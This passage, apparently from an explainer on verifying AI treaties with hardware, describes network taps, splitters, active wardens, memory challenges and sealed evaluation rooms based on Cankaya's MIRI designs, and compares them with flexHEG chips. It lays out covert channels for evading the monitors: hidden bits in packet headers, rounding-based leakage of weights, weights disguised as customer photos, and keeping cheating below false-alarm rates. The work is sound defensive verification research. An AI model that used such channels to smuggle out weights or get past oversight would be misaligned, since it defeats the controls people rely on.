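It also has to read far more data. The whole test-ban network sends 36 gigabytes a day to Vienna, according to the Seismological Society of America, or about 117 megabytes per working facility. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The records, however, are tiny. In Shavit's design, 100,000 chips that each took a snapshot every ten days would produce about 10,000 hashes a day, which take up a third of a megabyte. But the verifier gets only the hashes, so it can't examine the original data the way a seismologist who doubts a station's reading can examine the original signal.

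This volume of data rules out very old processors. A 6502 runs at about a million steps a second. Even if it could hash one byte per step, which is faster than it can actually go, it would need 23 days for one copy of the trillion-weight model. A monitoring chip could use a newer but still old design, but that chip would have far more transistors than inspectors could examine one by one.

Baker nevertheless argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI through chips would be no worse than some that arms controllers have managed. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check the hardware without exposing secrets, a problem Vavrek and colleagues consider unsolved even for radiation detectors. Baker's comparison is more convincing for costs and access. States have accepted inspectors at nuclear plants and disclosed the locations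 of their nuclear weapon bases, so there is precedent for disclosing data centre locations.

A treaty on AI model weights would probably involve guarding far fewer large data centres than there are test-ban stations, but many more devices. Each of 100,000 chips would need its own key, certificate and enclosure. The approval procedure that Crawford and Chadwick's users found burdensome would have to be largely automatic, and both sides would have to trust the automation too. The prover would also control nearly all the evidence that could contradict a false hash, because a secret training run leaves no trace in other countries comparable to the tremor from a nuclear test.

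## Hashing without a processor both sides trust

After decades of work, nuclear specialists still have no complex electronics that two rivals would both trust. In 2026 Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and several co-authors published designs that try to do without them. Each side would use processors that only it trusts. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones, mostly made of glass, that both can inspect. The hashing would also move from the AI chip to network taps, which copy the traffic on a data centre's links.

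### Following a model file past the tap

Suppose a prover loads a 2,000-gigabyte model from its storage machines onto a group of AI servers. Cankaya's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how a customer's request moves through a verification system. The model file would go through much the same steps if the link from storage had a tap.

The file travels as pulses of light through an optical fibre fitted with a passive splitter. The simplest kind of splitter is two fibres whose glass cores are fused so that part of the light crosses from one into the other. Perhaps 95 per cent continues to the servers and 5 per cent goes to the verifier's tap. The splitter has no electronics in which anyone could hide a function, and inspectors can check it with a microscope.

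The verifier built the tap, and the prover doesn't trust it. The tap reads the weights as they pass, divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group. Cankaya and colleagues use groups of 150 packets in one example. At 1,500 bytes a packet, the model would fill about 1.3 billion packets and produce about 9 million hashes, totaling roughly 280 megabytes. To keep its circuits simple, the tap doesn't detect where one file ends and another begins, so the verifier never receives a single hash of the whole model.

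The hashes leave the tap on one fibre, where a second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover has its own record of the traffic, so it can recompute every hash and compare. If the tap sent part of the weights instead of a hash, the prover would find a string it couldn't reproduce. Each side records the arrival times itself, because the tap could hide a message in the last digits of a precise timestamp.

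The prover then writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which file. The prover could lie in it, but the verifier can use it to ask for a complete model instead of an arbitrary slice of traffic. The prover also has to keep the original data or be able to reproduce the traffic bit for bit.

Forging a record is much harder here than on an AI chip. The prover can't sign a false hash with a stolen device key, because the verifier's own processor computes the hash from the light it receives. The prover would have to break into the tap or send the file by another route. Framing the prover is harder too, since the prover has a copy of every hash. A third country might still not know whose copy to believe, which is one reason to have the taps sign an append-only log.

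Hashing small pieces of traffic creates a new risk for the prover, because the verifier could work out their contents from the hashes. A chatbot sends its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up which one was sent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess most meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together solves the problem. The weights of an unknown model are far too unpredictable to guess this way.

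### Removing hidden signals

The splitter lets the prover see which hashes the tap sent, but the light could also carry other signals. A malicious tap might vary the gaps between hashes or slightly change the wavelength. The prover therefore adds its own device, which converts the light into electrical signals and retransmits the hashes as new light with new timing.

This device could now alter the hashes, because it comes last on the wire. Another splitter after it returns a copy to the verifier's tap, which checks that the hashes match those it sent. Pairs of guarantee processors have the same problem, since whoever supplies the last comparator can change the message. A splitter after the last device is a neat way to expose such changes. But a prover that only watches would discover that an encryption key had been stolen only after the key had left the building. It would do better to hold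 each batch of hashes until it has recomputed them.

The same parts appear in the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues would place between a data centre and the outside world. It also changes the traffic, because a prover might smuggle out the results of secret work in parts of the packets that nobody hashes. Every packet has a header with delivery information, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, a customer's computer could use port number 5000 to send a hidden 0 and 5001 to send a hidden 1. At 1,000 connections a second, this would leak about 10 megabytes a day.

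A component called an active warden overwrites these free choices, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues trace back to Simmons. Some of the replacement numbers have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connections. But if either side picked the numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, they get 1101. The result is random as long as one side chose at random, and the commitments prevent either side from seeing the other's number before choosing its own. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so both sides can check through their splitters that the warden used the right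 ones.

The warden also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, in a fixed order, with a fixed number for each connection. Without the fixed order and number, the prover could still send messages through the order in which packets from different customers leave.

A splitter leaves the original link running if the tap fails, but all traffic has to pass through the gateway, so a gateway failure would stop it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 AI chips might earn $100,000 a day, and its operator would lose that income while a gateway was down. Whoever controls the warden could also cut off the data centre on purpose. Both sides could use the splitters to see what had happened, but not to restore the connection.

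### Checking a sample

Months later, the verifier chooses some hashes and asks for the original data. The request travels over a one-way link, with a laser but no detector at the sending end and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them lets light through in one direction only. The prover uses splitters to watch for any light travelling the wrong way.

The prover sends the original data to a sealed evaluation room inside its own data centre, so the weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends at least three small clusters there, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same data, recomputes the hashes, reassembles the model file and tests whether the model is on the agreed list. If their results match, the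 clusters release a short verdict to both sides through the same kind of retransmission device.

Each cluster also has to check a customer's request by rerunning the model and comparing the result with the recorded answer. This takes a fast AI machine, which is far too complex for anyone to rule out a backdoor. Cankaya would pair it with a small checker, simple enough for its owner to trust. The checker would give the fast machine the model and the input but not the prover's recorded answer, then compare that answer with the machine's result. A machine rigged to help the prover couldn't match a false answer without access to it, so it would have to do the calculation properly. But the prover can write some of the inputs and might hide the false answer in them for a rigged machine to find. Using fast machines from several makers would make this harder.

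The clusters can be small because the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. In the example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing a prover that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records.

A model the prover loads only once is harder to find. Suppose the taps hash 20,000 terabytes of traffic in a month, and a forbidden model accounts for 2 of them, or 0.01 per cent. The verifier would then have only a 27 per cent chance of finding it with 3,200 checks. The verifier can use the manifest to check every file the prover calls a model, but it still has to find falsely labelled files by sampling. Its chances improve once the prover uses the model, because the prover will probably reload the model on other servers and will have to account for its output.

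Reruns also have to match the original almost perfectly. AI chips round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the checkers tolerate these differences, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in every token it sends out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining hidden channel.

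The remedy is to repeat the arithmetic exactly, which requires the prover to log its software versions, the arrangement of its chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a small language model. A reader of the draft of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* objected that one unpredictable component in the software would prevent the results from matching. Cankaya replied that common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running finished models but not for training.

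A later version might replace the evaluation room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. One existing system took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. But nobody has yet found a practical way to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside such a proof, and Cankaya treats the method as a backup for now.

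### Weights that never pass a tap

Taps record only traffic, so they miss any weights that were already in the servers' memory when the taps were installed. The prover could have loaded a forbidden model the week before and kept it there.

A memory challenge could deal with this. The verifier fills the memory with random data that can't be compressed, then requests the values at random positions and times the replies. If the prover had kept a model, some of the random data wouldn't fit, and the machine couldn't return every requested value in time. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, reading a server's own working memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, compared with one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server and at least three from a fast storage drive. Wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes,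 and wiping their drives would take hours. After that, any model from outside would have to pass through a tap.

The verifier can also issue memory challenges while the servers are working, asking for random pieces of the model that the prover claims to be running. Quick, correct answers would show that the approved model is there, but they would rule out other models only if the approved data filled the memory. The timing may not be precise enough either, because Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's. Storage drives also have some spare capacity where the prover might hide data from a wipe.

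Copper links are another gap, because passive splitters only work on light and Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its large racks with copper. Tapping copper requires either a device that receives the electrical signal and sends it on, or switches that their maker has built to copy the traffic. Cankaya expects either option to be expensive and to take at least a year before production could start. Google's groups of AI chips can contain more than 9,000 chips. If the chip network were tapped only between groups, a leading developer could complete a whole training run inside one group without any of its traffic passing through a tap.

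If the rest of the building is sealed and the memory was wiped, weights that move over copper must have arrived through a tapped link or been trained inside. If they were trained inside, the taps have no file to hash until the prover saves the model to storage or sends it elsewhere. The verifier would need other evidence to find it, such as computing time that the prover can't account for.

The prover could also send a forbidden model through the tap in disguise. Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on what someone can hide in prompts, pictures and other material from customers. The tap would hash a disguised file correctly, and the file would match its hash if the verifier asked for it. So the machines in the evaluation room would have to detect the weights hidden in, for example, a million holiday photographs.

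Encryption may become a bigger obstacle. On ordinary encrypted links, the data centre can keep the keys and use them later to decrypt the traffic in the evaluation room. But Nvidia is developing protected modes in which even the owner of the chips can't read the keys. A tap could still hash this traffic, but nobody could later show what it contained. The privacy features that cloud customers want could stop the taps from producing useful evidence, unless the two sides agreed to switch those features off on tapped links.

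Taps also do nothing about data centres the verifier doesn't know about, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* leaves that problem out of scope.

### Guards, cables and glass

The design needs no chip that both sides trust, but both must be sure that the tapped fibres are the only route for data in or out. This makes the building and its guards the root of trust. The verifier would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling of its taps, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. It would also use sensors to check for suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers. Inspectors from both sides would examine a random sample of splitters and isolators. If a microscope wasn't enough, they could replace a part at short notice and take the original to a laboratory.

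Cankaya is much stricter about chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes that a state should never trust a chip it didn't make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. When China is the verifier, its taps would therefore need Chinese processors. These should be easier to make than a leading AI chip, since Cankaya thinks the storage traffic of 256 AI chips could be hashed by a few mid-range 28-nanometre FPGAs. But a country without chip factories would have to rely on someone else's taps.

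Servers can also leak data by radio or through their power cables. Cankaya thinks keeping these leaks below a few kilobits a second is much easier than stopping them completely. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out the 2,000-gigabyte model would take about 500 years, but an order to start a secret job would get through in seconds. The evaluation room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's programmable machines handle the prover's weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room could be as small as three server racks, so guarding it very heavily is practical.

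Guards and inspectors can be bribed, threatened or recruited. Cankaya suggests the prover could require inspection teams with members from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another. The host state also controls roads, visas and the police outside the building. If it expels the verifier's staff, the verifier can no longer trust any data from the taps, though it will know that something has happened.

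### When the records don't match

Cankaya's proposal treats failed checks differently depending on what went wrong. If the prover can't produce the original data, or the data don't match the hash, the prover fails outright. If a rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about its settings, done something other than what it declared, or had a technical fault. If the trusted clusters disagree, they release no verdict, and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

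Even the outright failure could happen to an honest prover. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 million gigabytes of outgoing traffic a year. That would fill 45,000 large hard drives, costing about €22.5 million. If one drive in a hundred failed each year, the prover would lose 450 and would need backups of their data. Compression and more efficient message formats could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

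A malicious device in the evaluation room can also cause a fault on purpose to send a signal. If the verifier's cluster disagrees with the others whenever it finds a certain secret, each disagreement leaks one bit to the verifier. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before anyone becomes suspicious. They would also agree on a series of investigations, each requiring the prover to disclose more, until they can tell whether the cause was an error or cheating. Cankaya hasn't worked out those steps.

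Readers of the draft considered this its weakest part. One argued that a cheat could go through the checks and keep its violations about as frequent as ordinary false alarms, until the verifier's staff learned to ignore both. Others objected that the AI models meant to judge whether customers were using an approved model for a forbidden purpose would often be wrong. Weight commitments are less open to this objection, since a file's hash is either on the approved list or it isn't. The staff would still have to explain corrupted files, lost drives and clusters whose results differ.

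### What has been built

The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues released in April 2026, is still only a design. Their software simulation of the traffic cleaning ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one typical link at the edge of a data centre. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a small demonstration in a few months with comparatively cheap parts.

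Most of the parts exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and time its network traffic, and regulators rely on such records because traders have a motive to hide what they do. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch. In both cases, however, the device's users trust its owner. Nobody has yet built a warden into the circuits of an FPGA, or tested the complete arrangement of rival processors and splitters against people trying to defeat it. Ansari similarly complains that engineers have largely not examined the hardware mechanisms in AI policy proposals.

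Amodo Design, a research company in Sheffield, has compared different kinds of tap for light loss, reliability and delay, and is testing whether passive splitters work at the speeds of the newest links. These links have little light to spare. Cankaya expects that diverting 10 per cent of the light would measurably increase failures across a large data centre. Diverting 5 per cent would be safer but would give the tap a fainter signal.

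Amodo has also run early experiments on wiping memory. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a separate Amodo prototype that limits how fast a tray of servers can exchange data with others. Such a limit could hinder large training runs while allowing people to use finished models, but it doesn't hash anything. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo asks the British government to support this work. He acknowledges his company's commercial interest.

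Testing several methods together may reveal more than testing each one alone. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test which combinations of evidence, such as network records, attestation and power measurements, survive deliberate attack, and at what cost.

### Whether to keep trying for a shared chip

Besides offering an alternative, Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* urges researchers to give much lower priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. According to the flexHEG proposal, however, joint design and supervised production could create a guarantee processor acceptable to both states.

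Cankaya's strongest argument is that new AI hardware takes years to develop, whereas Cankaya wants a system that can go into existing data centres within weeks or months of an agreement. Taps for the fibres leaving a building may come close to that schedule, but taps on copper would take longer, and so might finding and training the guards. The flexHEG schedule was ambitious too. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a target of the end of 2025 for its work on "guaranteeable chips", and flexHEG's designers later argued that the device would be most useful if it was ready by 2027. Chips already in use would need new enclosures or would stay outside the system.

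Taps also look cheap. Cankaya estimates that the equipment for the links between a data centre and the outside world would add about 0.01 per cent to the data centre's cost, even with 100 times the expected traffic. Taps on the storage links would add 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, and taps on the optical links between AI chips another 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. These estimates cover equipment but not the guards, who would be needed day and night for years. A guarantee processor would cost more to develop, but its makers could spread that cost over millions of chips.

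Unlike a passive tap, flexHEG can enforce a treaty's rules. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed chips that would guarantee compliance automatically as well as help others verify it. According to the *flex HEGs memo*, such chips could, for example, limit the total computation in a training run or the amount of data it used. A tap can only report a violation, and the verifier may learn of it weeks later, when a sample happens to include it. That may be too late if the treaty is meant to prevent a training run that would give one side a decisive advantage. But a treaty that only requires weight commitments doesn't need enforcement by the chips, and many governments would refuse to give a rival that power.

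The two camps also make different assumptions about physical access. Cankaya doubts that any seal or enclosure will reliably resist a capable state in the near future, and so assumes cameras, sensors or guards wherever the equipment runs. FlexHEG's designers want to rely more on the enclosure. A self-disabling chip could keep enforcing its limits even after the host had expelled the inspectors, including in buildings too small to justify permanent guards. It could also monitor memory and copper links that taps miss. All this depends on an enclosure that can survive years in the prover's hands, which nobody has demonstrated.

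The approaches can be combined. Cankaya considers trusted chips and observation by splitters compatible, and expects observation to be quicker because building a supply chain that every country trusts would be a huge undertaking. FlexHEG's device with one processor from each bloc already relies on rivals checking each other's outputs. Both approaches would also benefit from the same small, secure processors. Cankaya's evaluation room needs several of them, and it is difficult to make even one that its own government can trust against software attacks.
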